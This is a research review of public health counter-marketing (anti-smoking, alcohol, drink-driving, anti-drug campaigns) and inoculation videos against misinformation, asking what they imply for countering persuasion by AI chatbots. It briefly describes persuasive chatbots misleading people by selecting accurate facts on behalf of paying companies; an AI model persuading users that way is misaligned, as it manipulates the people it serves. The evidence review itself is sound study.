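The weakness of this design is that it relies on memory, and teenagers who already dislike smoking may remember the advertisements better. Farrelly and colleagues think the bias is more likely to run the other way, because teenagers drawn to smoking may notice the advertisements more. They also looked at marijuana use, which the advertisements did not mention, and found no link with exposure. This makes it less likely that the frequent viewers were simply more cautious, but it does not rule out a difference specific to tobacco. Some of the researchers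 worked for the FDA. The study measured whether teenagers smoked a first cigarette, which does not always lead to a habit.

In 2012 the CDC began Tips From Former Smokers, a campaign for adults who already smoked. Its commercials showed former smokers living with the damage from smoking, and Florida paid to run many of them again. The state had secure funding because its voters had amended the constitution in 2007 to pay for tobacco education. *Effect of a Statewide Media Campaign on Smoking Cessation Among Florida Adults* covers 5,418 smokers and recent quitters whom the state surveyed between 2011 and 2018, when Florida spent about $160 million on advertising. From 2012 to 2016 the state's commercials came mostly from Tips. The researchers adjusted for the CDC's national broadcasts, so they measured what Florida's extra airings added.

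The researchers found that each additional 2,000 rating points in a year, or about twenty more showings per adult, was associated with 25% higher odds of trying to quit. About 66% of the smokers tried to quit in a given year, so 25% higher odds would raise that figure to roughly 71%. Statewide, this came to about 333,000 additional smokers trying to quit each year, at a cost of about $60 each. Most attempts to quit fail, and the researchers did not count successes. In every year with a published response rate, fewer than 11% of the people the state contacted took part in the surveys.

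### A cohort with no lasting effect

Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no benefit from the advertising. They used a national study that surveys American students in their last year of school and follows some of them afterwards. They measured each student's exposure by the rating points that "truth" and state campaigns had bought in the local television market over the previous year, then checked who was smoking at 19 or 20, in follow-up surveys from 2002 to 2017. Among 7,502 students who had never smoked, those from markets with heavy advertising were as likely to have started as those from markets with little. The same was true of daily smoking among 11,998 students who had not smoked every day at 18. In one check, which left out students with incomplete answers, those with the most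 exposure were more likely to start.

Rating points avoid the problem of selective memory, so this result deserves weight against the studies that relied on recall. But they are a crude measure, because they give everyone in a city the same score, including teenagers who never watch television, and leave out online advertising. Colston and colleagues suggest that the campaigns' effects faded over time, or that advertisements made for younger teenagers had little effect on people leaving home.

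The design also does not measure whether the campaigns kept people from starting to smoke before 18, which was much of their purpose. A girl whom "truth" had persuaded at 14 would have entered this study at 18 as someone who had never smoked, and the researchers would have compared her only with others who had never smoked, not with classmates who had started at 15. The result is therefore evidence that advertising seen at 18 does not protect people at 20, but it does not show how many reached 18 without smoking because of earlier advertisements. Most earlier research, including work on the same national study, had found less smoking among school students with more exposure to the advertisements.

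Together, the evaluations support a moderate effect that lasts while a campaign is on the air and perhaps for a few years after, but they do not show that a campaign protects people for life.

### What the industry's money bought

Cigarette companies reported spending $33.3 billion on advertising and promotion in 2000–02, about 100 times what the first national "truth" campaign cost. Most of that money did not pay for messages. The companies spent about $725 million on newspaper, magazine and billboard advertising over the three years, roughly twice the campaign's cost. They had no commercials on television, where "truth" ran its commercials.

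The Federal Trade Commission's tables show how far the companies' spending has moved away from advertising as most people understand it.

| Year | Total spending on cigarette promotion | Share for advertising in the media | Share for discounts and payments to shops and wholesalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $361 million | 82% | 9% |
| 1985 | $2.5 billion | 38% | 22% |
| 2002 | $12.5 billion | 1% | 77% |
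| 2022 | $8.0 billion | 0.2% | 96% |

Media here means television, radio, newspapers, magazines, billboards, public transport and the internet. The rest of the money was spent on coupons, gifts, free samples, events and displays in shops. The categories changed over the years and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Consumer media also accounted for little of the $8.6 billion that cigarette and smokeless tobacco makers together spent in 2022. RTI International's *Tobacco Industry Monitoring Report* (2024), prepared for Florida's tobacco programme, puts the share at 0.2%, or $18.4 million.

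That last figure is probably somewhat low as a measure of persuasion. A commercial advertising database put all tobacco advertising in consumer media at $42.5 million in 2022, a higher figure partly because it includes cigars and e-cigarettes. Some payments to shops also buy attention by securing a good place on the shelf. In 2022 cigarette companies paid retailers $247 million in such allowances and spent $37 million on shop displays, so a generous count would put persuasion at about 4% of their budget. The $8.6 billion also leaves out e-cigarettes, whose largest makers spent $859 million in 2021, according to the CDC.

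Some health campaigns have matched or outspent cigarette companies in the media, even when the companies' media spending is counted generously. The revived "truth" campaign spent $55.6 million on media in its 2016 financial year. Cigarette companies spent about $49 million in 2016 on magazines, billboards and their own websites combined. The CDC and the FDA were also running national campaigns at the time.

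Tobacco companies competed on price, by choice or because the law forced them to, while anti-smoking advertisers had television almost to themselves. The health campaigns therefore did not overcome a hundred times as much persuasion as their own. Their record is not evidence that a counter-marketer can beat an AI persuader that spends twelve times as much on messages.

The discounts still worked against the campaigns. In 2022 they came to $6.9 billion on 173.5 billion cigarettes, or about 79 cents per pack of twenty, so a smoker who had seen a Tips commercial could still find cigarettes cheaper afterward. The campaigns did face a rich opponent, but it was cutting the price of cigarettes and seldom arguing about them. Companies that sell through chatbots can cut prices and argue for their products at the same time.

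Tobacco companies can also return to media advertising when they have a new product. Ad spending on Zyn, a brand of nicotine pouches, rose from about $613,000 in 2022 to $28.1 million in 2023, more than half of the tobacco ad spending that RTI International tracked that year.

### Other explanations for the fall in smoking

Cigarette smoking among American adults fell from 23.3% in 2000 to 9.9% in 2024, according to the American Lung Association's *Key Findings*, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *News & Updates* reports a further fall in 2025. Campaigns were only one of several pressures on smoking in those years.

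"truth" may have succeeded because its message was unusually good. It turned teenagers against the tobacco companies, as California's campaign had done after voters there approved a tobacco tax in 1988. A hostile message about a manipulative sponsor might also work against AI persuasion, but the record does not show that attacking the companies was necessary. The Fairness Doctrine messages stressed the dangers to health, Tips showed people who were ill, and The Real Cost warned about looks and addiction. All three were associated with less smoking or more attempts to quit. Researchers have found that strong emotion and graphic images are more effective than milder approaches at getting smokers to quit, and an advertisement can use both without mentioning a company.

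Taxes are a more serious rival explanation. Lewit and colleagues estimated that a 10% rise in price lowers the share of teenagers who smoke by about 12%. By that estimate, the fall they attributed to the Fairness Doctrine messages is what a price rise of about 17% would produce. When a state raises its tax and launches a campaign together, as California did, the two effects are hard to separate. The better evaluations account for taxes or prices. Lewit and colleagues adjusted for local prices and still found that the messages had an effect. In the Florida study of adults, all ten media markets had the same state tax, so a tax could not explain why smokers tried to quit more often in markets that had received more advertising. But the researchers also compared different years, so a statewide change during those years could still have affected the result.

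Smoke-free laws are harder to rule out as an alternative explanation, because they spread during the years that most of these studies cover. Colston and colleagues adjusted for cigarette prices but not for these laws. The same researchers warn that smoke-free laws, higher taxes and the increase in the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 may have made many older evaluations out of date. The campaigns and the laws also reinforced each other. Publicity about the 1964 report encouraged some states to raise their tobacco taxes, and California's tax later paid for advertisements. A counter-marketer who borrows only the advertisements should expect a smaller effect than the whole programme had.

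The absence of tobacco companies from television matters most for AI, because companies and political groups that use chatbots to persuade people have no reason to stop. Only the Fairness Doctrine years show what happened when tobacco companies were still advertising there. Lewit and colleagues found that before the replies began, each extra hour of television a day was associated with a 1.1-point higher chance that a teenager smoked. The commercials may have caused this, or teenagers who watched a lot of television may have differed in other ways. In the first year of the replies the link disappeared, with an extra hour associated with a 0.1-point lower chance. The chance was 0.2 points higher in the second year and 0.6 points higher in the third. The third-year estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, about half of the original link had returned while stations were still airing one reply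 for every three commercials.

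## Why alcohol and drug campaigns achieved less

Most anti-smoking campaigns aired after cigarette commercials had left American television. Alcohol companies still advertise widely, so campaigns about drinking are a closer parallel to countering AI persuasion. By contrast, nobody may lawfully advertise illegal drugs. Campaigns about alcohol and illegal drugs have both mostly disappointed, so competing advertising cannot fully explain why.

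### What alcohol campaigns changed

*Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns to Reduce Alcohol Consumption and Harm* (Young, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 24 studies of campaigns about drinking, excluding drink-driving and college campus campaigns. It rated two studies strong, four moderate and 18 weak. Two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group, so a change after the campaign could have had other causes.

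Thirteen of the studies measured drinking. Six of these compared people who received the campaign with people who did not, or followed the audience over time, and five of the six found no significant difference. The exception was a study in Townsville, Australia, where some drinkers received a letter before a television advertisement aired. Their drinking on a typical day fell by 47%, while drinking rose among people who got only the letter, only the advertisement or neither. Young and colleagues rated the study weak, and such a large effect would need to be replicated before a health agency relied on it.

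This comparison is a little unfair to the campaigns, because only six of the 13 set out to reduce drinking. The others aimed to inform people, change their attitudes or get them into treatment. But even among those six, three made no significant difference.

Campaigns did better at teaching facts, especially unfamiliar ones. Denmark ran a campaign every year, and more people knew the recommended drinking limits after each one. In California, where people already knew the main facts about alcohol, a campaign did not increase knowledge. Learning the facts did not reliably change how much people planned to drink. After a campaign in Western Australia about alcohol and cancer, the share of women who said they were likely to drink less rose from 17% to 30%, but drinkers who knew of the campaign were no more likely to say this than drinkers who had not heard of it.

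Young and colleagues suggest two reasons why alcohol campaigns achieved less than anti-smoking ones. Anti-smoking advertisers could ask people to quit and give them a telephone number for help. Alcohol campaigns rarely made such a simple request, and treatment services mostly cater for very heavy drinkers. The campaigns also had to compete with alcohol marketing and a culture that favours drinking.

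More recent reviews have not changed this conclusion. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (Guindon, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 earlier reviews and found consistent evidence that people drink less where alcohol is harder to buy, for example because there are fewer shops or a higher minimum age. It found too little evidence to judge either government advertising about alcohol or limits on the industry's advertising, so the research does not yet confirm that health campaigns would work better if alcohol companies advertised less.

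### The better record on drink-driving

Campaigns against drink-driving have a stronger reputation. In *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, the Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US panel that assesses public health programmes, summarises eight studies published up to 2000. The median fall in alcohol-related crashes was 13%. In Victoria, Australia, a campaign cost about $400,000 a month and saved an estimated $8.3 million a month in medical bills, lost work, suffering and damage. The panel recommends such campaigns only where organisers plan them carefully, reach enough people and can build on other measures, such as visible policing.

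Drink-driving is easier to campaign against than drinking. People can avoid it on a given evening by taking a taxi, without giving up alcohol, and the police can punish those who drive drunk anyway. Alcohol companies advertise drinking, but they do not publicly argue for driving afterwards.

Later research makes the success less certain. *A systematic review* (Yadav and Kobayashi, 2015) covered 19 studies. In studies that could separate the effect of advertising from that of any increase in policing, crashes or injuries fell by a median of 15.1%. In those that could not, the median fall was 8.6%, and results ranged from a 36.4% fall to a 14.6% rise. Yadav and Kobayashi also pooled seven studies to estimate roughly how the share of crashes involving alcohol had changed. They found no change, with a margin of error of about 6% either way. Four of the seven studies were of low quality, and they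 attributed the null result to differences between the studies.

Evidence on road safety campaigns in general suggests a larger role for policing. *Meta-analysis of the effect of road safety campaigns on accidents*, by Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa, combined 67 studies and estimated that campaigns reduced accidents by 9% on average. A presentation for campaign planners by Cliff (2024) cites a breakdown by Rune Elvik, Truls Vaa and Alena Høye, in which crashes fell by 13% when campaigns came with enforcement but rose by 1% when they used mass media alone. The uncertainty range for the 1% estimate runs from a 9% fall to a 12% rise, so advertising alone might still help a little.

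Cliff's explanation is that drivers fear a penalty more than they fear death. He cites a survey in which 80% of drivers rated themselves better than average. Drivers who think they are too skilled to crash can still imagine the police stopping them. But the American task force found that warnings about arrest worked no better than warnings about injury or social disapproval.

It is also possible that the policing, rather than the publicity, accounts for most of the reduction in crashes. *The effects of drink-driving checkpoints on crashes*, which combines the results of many studies, gives no sign that paid publicity makes checkpoints more effective. The best-designed trial, *Long-Term Effects of a Multi-Component Community-Level Intervention* (Saltz and Paschall, 2025), could not separate the two effects because it tested both at once. It followed 24 randomly chosen Californian cities. In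 half of them, also picked at random, police ran checkpoints, patrols and undercover visits to bars between 2013 and 2016, and publicised them on radio and social media. From the start of the programme to 2021, drivers aged 15 to 30 in those cities had 12% fewer night-time, single-vehicle crashes, which researchers use as a stand-in for drink-driving. Cities that carried out more of the programme did not see larger falls.

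### The campaign against drugs

Unlike alcohol campaigns, the US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign had no rival advertiser, targeted illegal products, and made a simple request. *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, states that Congress approved more than $1.2 billion for the campaign between 1998 and 2004. For each advertising slot the campaign bought, the media company had to donate public service time or programming of equal value.

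Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, reported the main evaluation, which Congress had required. Interviewers visited a national sample of young people at home in four rounds between September 1999 and June 2004, starting with 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 and finishing with 5,126. Participants heard the sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a laptop's touch screen, so their parents could not overhear. The laptop also played recent advertisements, and participants reported how often they had seen each one. Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, add that later rounds included a decoy, either an advertisement that had never aired or one meant for parents, to check how reliable their recall was.

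The campaign reached its audience. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) reports that more than 94% of young people recalled at least one anti-drug message a month, and the typical young person recalled two or three a week. But those who recalled more messages were no more opposed to marijuana than those who recalled fewer. Marijuana use was the same in 2004 as in 2000, regardless of how much of the campaign people had seen.

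There were also signs of a boomerang effect, in which a message pushes people towards the behaviour it opposes. Among young people who recalled fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% said in the next round that they would definitely not use marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who recalled twelve or more. Between the last two rounds, those who had seen more advertisements were slightly more likely to start using the drug.

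The campaign's lack of benefit is much better established than the harm. The apparent harm may arise because teenagers who were already curious about marijuana paid more attention to advertisements about it. The researchers adjusted for earlier attitudes and many other differences, but they could not assign advertisements at random, and Hornik and Jacobsohn call the evidence of harm tentative. Scheier (2010), which Young and colleagues rated a strong study, found that older teenagers did less binge drinking as they became more aware of the campaign, but younger ones did not.

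Changing the advertisements did not appear to help, though poor advertisements would be the simplest explanation for the campaign's results. In October 2002 the government dropped the mixture of messages about confidence, healthy alternatives and harm, and concentrated on the harm from marijuana. It also began testing every television commercial before broadcast and shifted its main target from ages 11–14 to ages 14–16. Young people liked the newer advertisements better, but Orwin and colleagues found no benefit from the new approach, and possibly a higher rate of starting marijuana among those who saw more of it. The campaign did get more parents to talk to their children about drugs, but this had little effect on the children.

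Hornik and Jacobsohn offer two other explanations. Young people already heard many anti-drug messages from school, parents and television programmes, so about a minute a week of advertising may have added little. The advertisements may also have made drug use look common. A 14-year-old who sees an advertisement about refusing marijuana from friends could conclude that most people's friends offer it. Orwin and colleagues' results fit this second explanation, because young people who saw more of the advertisements went on to have weaker anti-drug norms and a less favourable view of their peers' behaviour.

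A later version of the campaign seems to have avoided the problem. Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign* reprints the conclusions of Michael Slater and colleagues, who studied advertisements that linked staying off marijuana with independence and personal ambition. Young people who reported seeing more of these advertisements were less likely to start using it, although the researchers warn that this finding also depends on what people remembered. A campaign against AI persuasion could repeat the original mistake by announcing that millions of voters now take advice from chatbots, because that may make the habit look normal.

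### When the persuader pays for the counter-campaign

From 1998 to 2002 the cigarette company Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", in which well-behaved teenagers explained why they did not smoke. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) compared the campaign with "truth" among the same students in seven communities between 2000 and 2002.

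The researchers had planned an experiment in which some communities would receive extra "truth" advertising. The extra airtime hardly changed how many students noticed the campaign, and smoking did not differ between the communities, so the researchers compared students by how often they remembered seeing each campaign.

Among students who did not smoke at the start, those who often saw "truth" had 25% lower odds of taking up smoking than those who rarely saw it. There was no such difference for "Think. Don't Smoke". Students who often saw the company's advertisements also had 76% higher odds of coming to say that they would smoke soon, but this was the only one of five measures of intention that worsened, and fewer than 7% of students had seen the campaign often. "Think. Don't Smoke" strengthened some anti-smoking attitudes, but almost entirely among students who were unlikely to smoke anyway.

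Memory could distort these results too, and only 47% of the original students stayed in the study to the end. One of the researchers worked for the foundation that ran "truth". The comparison is still useful because the same students answered the same questions about both campaigns. But it cannot show whether the sponsor or the message made the difference, because Philip Morris never paid for advertisements like those of "truth".

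Alcohol companies ask people to drink responsibly. Young and colleagues cite a review which found that audiences thought these messages ambiguous and did not change their behaviour in response. A drinker can apply the word "responsibly" to almost any number of drinks, whereas the Danish campaign gave people a limit. A chatbot company that asked its customers to use AI responsibly would also leave them without a clear limit.

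In *What is the effect of industry- and public health-funded alcohol messages*, Neil-Sztramko, Clark and colleagues (2026) conclude that messages about safer drinking may work better when they come from public health bodies or charities than from companies that sell alcohol. They count state-owned sellers among the companies. A government body that earns money from the product can therefore also have a conflict of interest.

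Sellers can also stop the counter-message. In late 2017, researchers and the government of Yukon, a territory in northern Canada, began putting warning labels on bottles and cans in the government-run liquor store in Whitehorse. One warned that alcohol can cause cancer. Alcohol industry trade groups questioned the government's authority to add the labels and raised the possibility of legal claims, including defamation. The government halted the labelling after about a month and later resumed it without the cancer warning.

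The industry did not have to refute the claim or buy advertisements, so a spending ratio based on advertising would miss this kind of power. The industry also acted without waiting for proof that labels work. Alcohol Focus Scotland's *Rapid literature review on the impact of health messaging and product information* reports only mixed support for the idea that health messages on packaging improve consumers' knowledge, and Guindon and colleagues could not conclude whether warning labels reduce drinking.

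### What separated success from failure

Five conditions could explain why some of these campaigns worked and others did not.

| Campaign | Rival promotion in the same media | Clear request | Supporting law | Independent sponsor | Enough exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US anti-smoking messages, 1967–70 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Less smoking |
| Drink-driving campaigns | Not for the act itself | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In the better campaigns | Probably fewer crashes |
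| Alcohol campaigns | Yes | Often not | Weak | Yes | Varied | More knowledge, little change in drinking |
| US anti-drug campaign, 1999–2004 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No benefit, possible harm |
| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Not on television | Yes | Partly | No | Low | No fewer new smokers |

The best-supported requirement for a successful campaign is enough exposure. The good results the American task force found came from campaigns that bought plenty of airtime. But the anti-drug campaign shows that money and reach are not enough.

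The case for backing campaigns with law is moderately strong. The Californian trial was randomised, and the figures Cliff cites favour campaigns that come with enforcement. Neither shows how much the messages added to the effect of the policing.

The evidence that campaigns need an independent sponsor is weaker. The findings on tobacco and alcohol agree, but companies also chose blander messages than health agencies did, so researchers have not separated the effect of the sponsor's name from the effect of the content. That distinction may not matter much when deciding who should run a campaign, because whoever pays usually chooses the content as well.

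A sensible explanation is that alcohol and drug campaigns achieved less because they made less clear requests, but these studies hardly test it. Young and colleagues infer it from the contrast between smoking and drinking, which differ in many other ways. To test it, researchers would have to run two versions of a campaign that differed only in what they asked people to do.

Of the five explanations, the absence of competing marketing matters most for AI but has the weakest support. Anti-smoking messages reduced smoking while cigarette commercials were still running, and the anti-drug campaign failed even though it had no competing marketing. Alcohol marketing may well have weakened the campaigns about drinking, but nobody has compared similar alcohol campaigns with and without it.

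The anti-drug campaign met all five conditions and still failed, so something else must matter, most likely whether the message is new to its audience. The Fairness Doctrine messages brought an unfamiliar case against smoking to evening television, and alcohol campaigns taught people most where they knew least. Teenagers, however, had heard the case against drugs for years. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and no study here set out to test it. If it is right, people who have often heard that AI can mislead would gain little from another general warning, but they might learn something from being told who paid for the recommendation on their screen.

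## Whether inoculation lasts and works at scale

Inoculation prepares people for a promoter's arguments, whereas most anti-smoking and anti-drug advertisers argued against the product itself. This would suit a counter-marketer with little money, because people who had learned to resist would go on resisting while the persuader kept paying for messages. That advantage depends on how long the effect lasts and how well the lesson reaches people who did not volunteer to learn it.

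### How inoculation is meant to work

William McGuire tested inoculation in the early 1960s by showing people weakened arguments against something they already believed, then confronting them with a strong attack on it. According to Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, these people resisted the attack better than those who had read only arguments in favour of the belief, or nothing at all.

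An inoculation message has two parts, which *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* calls motivational threat and refutational pre-emption. The threat is a warning that someone will try to change the person's mind, which gives them a reason to prepare. The refutation presents a weak version of the coming argument and explains what is wrong with it, so they have an answer ready.

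Suppose a father believes that the measles vaccine is safe. A message might warn him that he will soon hear that nobody tested it properly, state that claim in a sentence or two, and then describe the trials. If he reads an article a week later that makes the full claim with charts and quotations from doctors, he will already have heard a reply. The message should state the claim only briefly, because including the charts and quotations might persuade him that it is true.

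This protects one belief. A lesson about a technique might instead explain that frightening stories often rest on a single unusual case, and give a harmless example. It would teach the father nothing about the measles vaccine, and he would have to notice the technique himself in claims about vaccines, crime or food and decide what it implies about each claim.

The older evidence mostly concerns single beliefs. Szabó and colleagues report that Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis of 50 years of inoculation research confirmed McGuire's central prediction. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes climate research in which inoculation gave full protection even when the attack came a week after the lesson.

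Those experiments measured whether people held on to a belief. Researchers testing inoculation on social media have mostly measured whether people can name a manipulation technique, because a platform's survey tool may allow only one question.

### Advertisements on YouTube and Instagram

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos, each about one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent argument, false choices between two options, scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of their argument. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 participants, people who watched the videos became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content.

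In a field study of 22,632 people, the researchers then ran videos as YouTube advertisements aimed at Americans who followed political news. YouTube gave viewers a one-question quiz within a day. According to van der Linden and colleagues, viewers were on average about 5 to 10% better at naming the technique than people who had not seen a video.

The Instagram campaign against fearmongering produced a much larger figure. In February 2025, 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 received the 19-second video. About 12% of them (45,285) watched at least half of it, and van der Linden and colleagues invited only these people to take the quiz. The quiz showed an invented headline and asked which of two techniques the headline used. Of the 403 viewers who answered, 59.6% were correct, compared with 38.2% of 403 people in a control group. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a margin of error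 of about 7 points.

The respondents were a small and unusual set of people, since fewer than 1% of those invited in either group answered. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers chose the control group by birth month. They also invited people in that group whether or not they would have watched half a video about manipulation, so the viewers, who were interested enough to keep watching, may have been better at the quiz from the start.

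The quiz itself had weaknesses. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, and viewers did only about 10 points better. The control group did worse than chance, perhaps because the researchers put the right answer on the left, where a careless tap was less likely to land. The wrong answer was "false dilemma", and viewers may have chosen "fearmongering" only because the advertisement had made them think of it. Nobody saw a fair headline, so the quiz could not show whether viewers had begun to see fearmongering where there was none.

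If the video had no effect on people who scrolled past, a gain of 21 points among 12% of the audience averages about 2.6 points across the whole audience. That is roughly 9,700 more people who could pick the right answer. At $8.25 per thousand showings, the advertising cost about $7,300, or 76 cents for each of them. Florida paid about $60 for each additional attempt to quit smoking, but an attempt to quit is much closer to a changed life than a correct quiz answer is.

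### The 2024 European election campaign

The largest campaign so far ran before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Moonshot, a company that tries to reduce online harms, worked on it with Google and its Jigsaw unit, and describes it in *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*. Their animated videos showed a detective spotting scapegoating, smears against opponents, and information taken out of context. The advertisements reached more than 120 million people in five countries on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The main audience was people aged 45 and over.

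YouTube surveyed 304,565 people, about one for every 400 reached, within 48 hours. Recognition of the technique was 1.53% higher on average among people who had seen a video. The advertisement had no effect in three of the twelve combinations of country and video. Moonshot multiplies the gain for each video by the number of people that video reached, and concludes that more than 1.5 million people became better at recognising manipulation. This estimate assumes that everyone reached would have answered as the respondents did, and it relies on answers given within 48 hours.

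The European gain is close to the 2.6 points that the Instagram campaign achieved across its whole audience, so much of the apparent difference between the two campaigns may come from whom the researchers counted.

Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested the same videos three months after the election. They randomly assigned 19,735 people aged 45 and over to watch either one of the videos or career highlights of the footballer Lionel Messi, then asked them to judge a series of posts. The statistically significant effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 53% of it at the low end and 65% at the high end. The 50-second videos improved judgement more consistently than the 20-second versions, but advertisers can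 make the shorter ones impossible to skip.

Two of the videos mainly helped people with more education. Moonshot reports that the scapegoating video produced an improvement of 3.7% among people with high educational attainment and 0.6% among those with low attainment. The video about missing context helped both groups similarly. Missing context was also the hardest technique to recognise. Across all participants, Biddlestone and colleagues found that people identified it correctly 36% of the time, compared with 53% for scapegoating and 58% for smears, on questions with four possible answers. Of the three lessons, the one on missing context is closest to what an AI persuader does, because persuasive chatbots often mislead by selecting accurate facts.

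### From naming a technique to resisting it

None of these advertising campaigns measured whether viewers rejected a claim they would otherwise have accepted, and none measured votes.

People also have to notice a manipulation technique without being prompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculation helps people recognise techniques in a direct test. They examined whether people who had learned about emotional manipulation would also spot it in a feed and avoid the posts that used it, and found a limited benefit.

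McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got a better result with 2,430 people in Britain, using real misinformation posts on a simulated social media platform. Inoculated people engaged less with the posts, and inoculation worked better than labelling the posts as false, though it protected people against some posts more than others.

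Two advertising campaigns on X, formerly Twitter, targeted 967,640 users, and *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) reports no meaningful change in what they shared. However, X matched advertisements to the chosen users so loosely that most of them may never have seen the inoculation video. The result is therefore weak evidence against inoculation, but no field study has shown that it changes what people do online beyond clicking a link. On Instagram, 0.31% of showings to people who had seen the video led to a click for more information, against 0.11% in the control group.

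### Better judgement or more suspicion

If inoculation taught people to reject all frightening messages, true or false, it would weaken health campaigns such as Tips From Former Smokers as well as the persuasion it is meant to counter.

Psychologists separate better judgement from greater suspicion with signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. They assume that each headline gives a reader some impression of truth, stronger on average for true headlines than for false ones, and that the reader accepts every headline above a certain cut-off. A lesson can move the cut-off, so that the reader accepts fewer headlines of every kind. It can also sharpen the impressions, so that true and false headlines become easier to tell apart. Researchers measure that sharpness with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

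d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reader who accepts true and false headlines equally often has a d′ of 0. Suppose someone judges 100 true and 100 false headlines before and after a lesson.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ |
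|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| After, if the lesson only made the reader stricter | 71 | 29 | 1.1 |
| After, if the lesson improved the reader's judgement | 80 | 29 | 1.4 |

The reader accepts 11 fewer false headlines in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at those would judge the two equally successful. Subtracting the number of false headlines accepted from the number of true ones accepted can also mislead, because the difference grows from 40 to 42 for the reader who only became stricter.

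*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used this approach to reanalyse five studies of the online games Bad News and Go Viral!. In Bad News, players learn common tricks by playing a producer of misinformation. When the studies used comparable true and false headlines, neither game made players better at telling them apart. Players became more likely to call headlines false, including true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider this potentially harmful, because a person who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may be harmed more than one who believes a trivial rumour.

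Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, disagree. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, had helped develop the YouTube videos.

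*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines data on 30,530 people from 30 experiments. Its results are closer to those of Modirrousta-Galian and Higham. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers improved this ability without making them stricter.

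The choice of headlines may explain part of the disagreement. If a test uses lurid false headlines and dull true ones, anyone who has learned to distrust lurid language will score well. The same person could do badly with ordinary news, where lurid language is a less reliable sign that a story is false.

The experiments also differ in what they ask people to tell apart. Biddlestone and colleagues asked people how manipulative posts were, comparing a post that blamed teenagers' online shopping for the failure of local businesses with a plain statistic about shopping addiction. People who watched the long videos rated the manipulative posts as more manipulative, and their ratings of the neutral posts did not change. That counts against the fear that the videos make people suspicious of posts in general, but it does not show that viewers could pick out a false claim in neutral wording.

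*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial led by Gordon Pennycook that bears directly on the Instagram video. A lesson about emotional manipulation improved people's discernment only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. The best reading of the dispute is that inoculation makes people somewhat better at spotting manipulative wording, while its effect on their judgement of truth is small and depends on the lesson and the test.

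### Decay and booster doses

Five months after the Instagram video ran, van der Linden and colleagues repeated the quiz and found a gap of 22 points between viewers and the control group, about the same as before. Only 244 viewers answered, against 432 people in the control group, and the researchers could not tell whether any of them had answered the first quiz. The viewers who responded may have been the most interested. The control group's score rose by about 6 points between the two quizzes although it had seen no video, so scores can change substantially for reasons unrelated to the video.

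Other studies have found that the effect wears off. In a series of experiments, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*) found that lessons in text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. People lost their resistance largely because they forgot the lesson, and a booster that refreshed their memory restored some of the protection.

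If forgetting is the main problem, short lessons on one technique should last longer than broad ones. Van der Linden and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, and suggest it may explain their five-month result. But single-technique lessons give narrower protection, so a counter-marketer who wanted people to recognise ten techniques might need ten campaigns, each with its own boosters.

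Three months after the European campaign, only about 3% of the people who watched the videos for Biddlestone and colleagues' experiment said they had seen them online before. They were no better at detecting manipulation than people who had never seen the videos, and appeared to be worse. This is not a fair test of boosters, because seven of the 12 countries had been outside the main advertising campaign, and people who wrongly remember seeing a video may also answer other questions carelessly.

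A booster that repeats a warning people already know well might have as little effect as the American anti-drug campaign did.

### Inoculation written by AI

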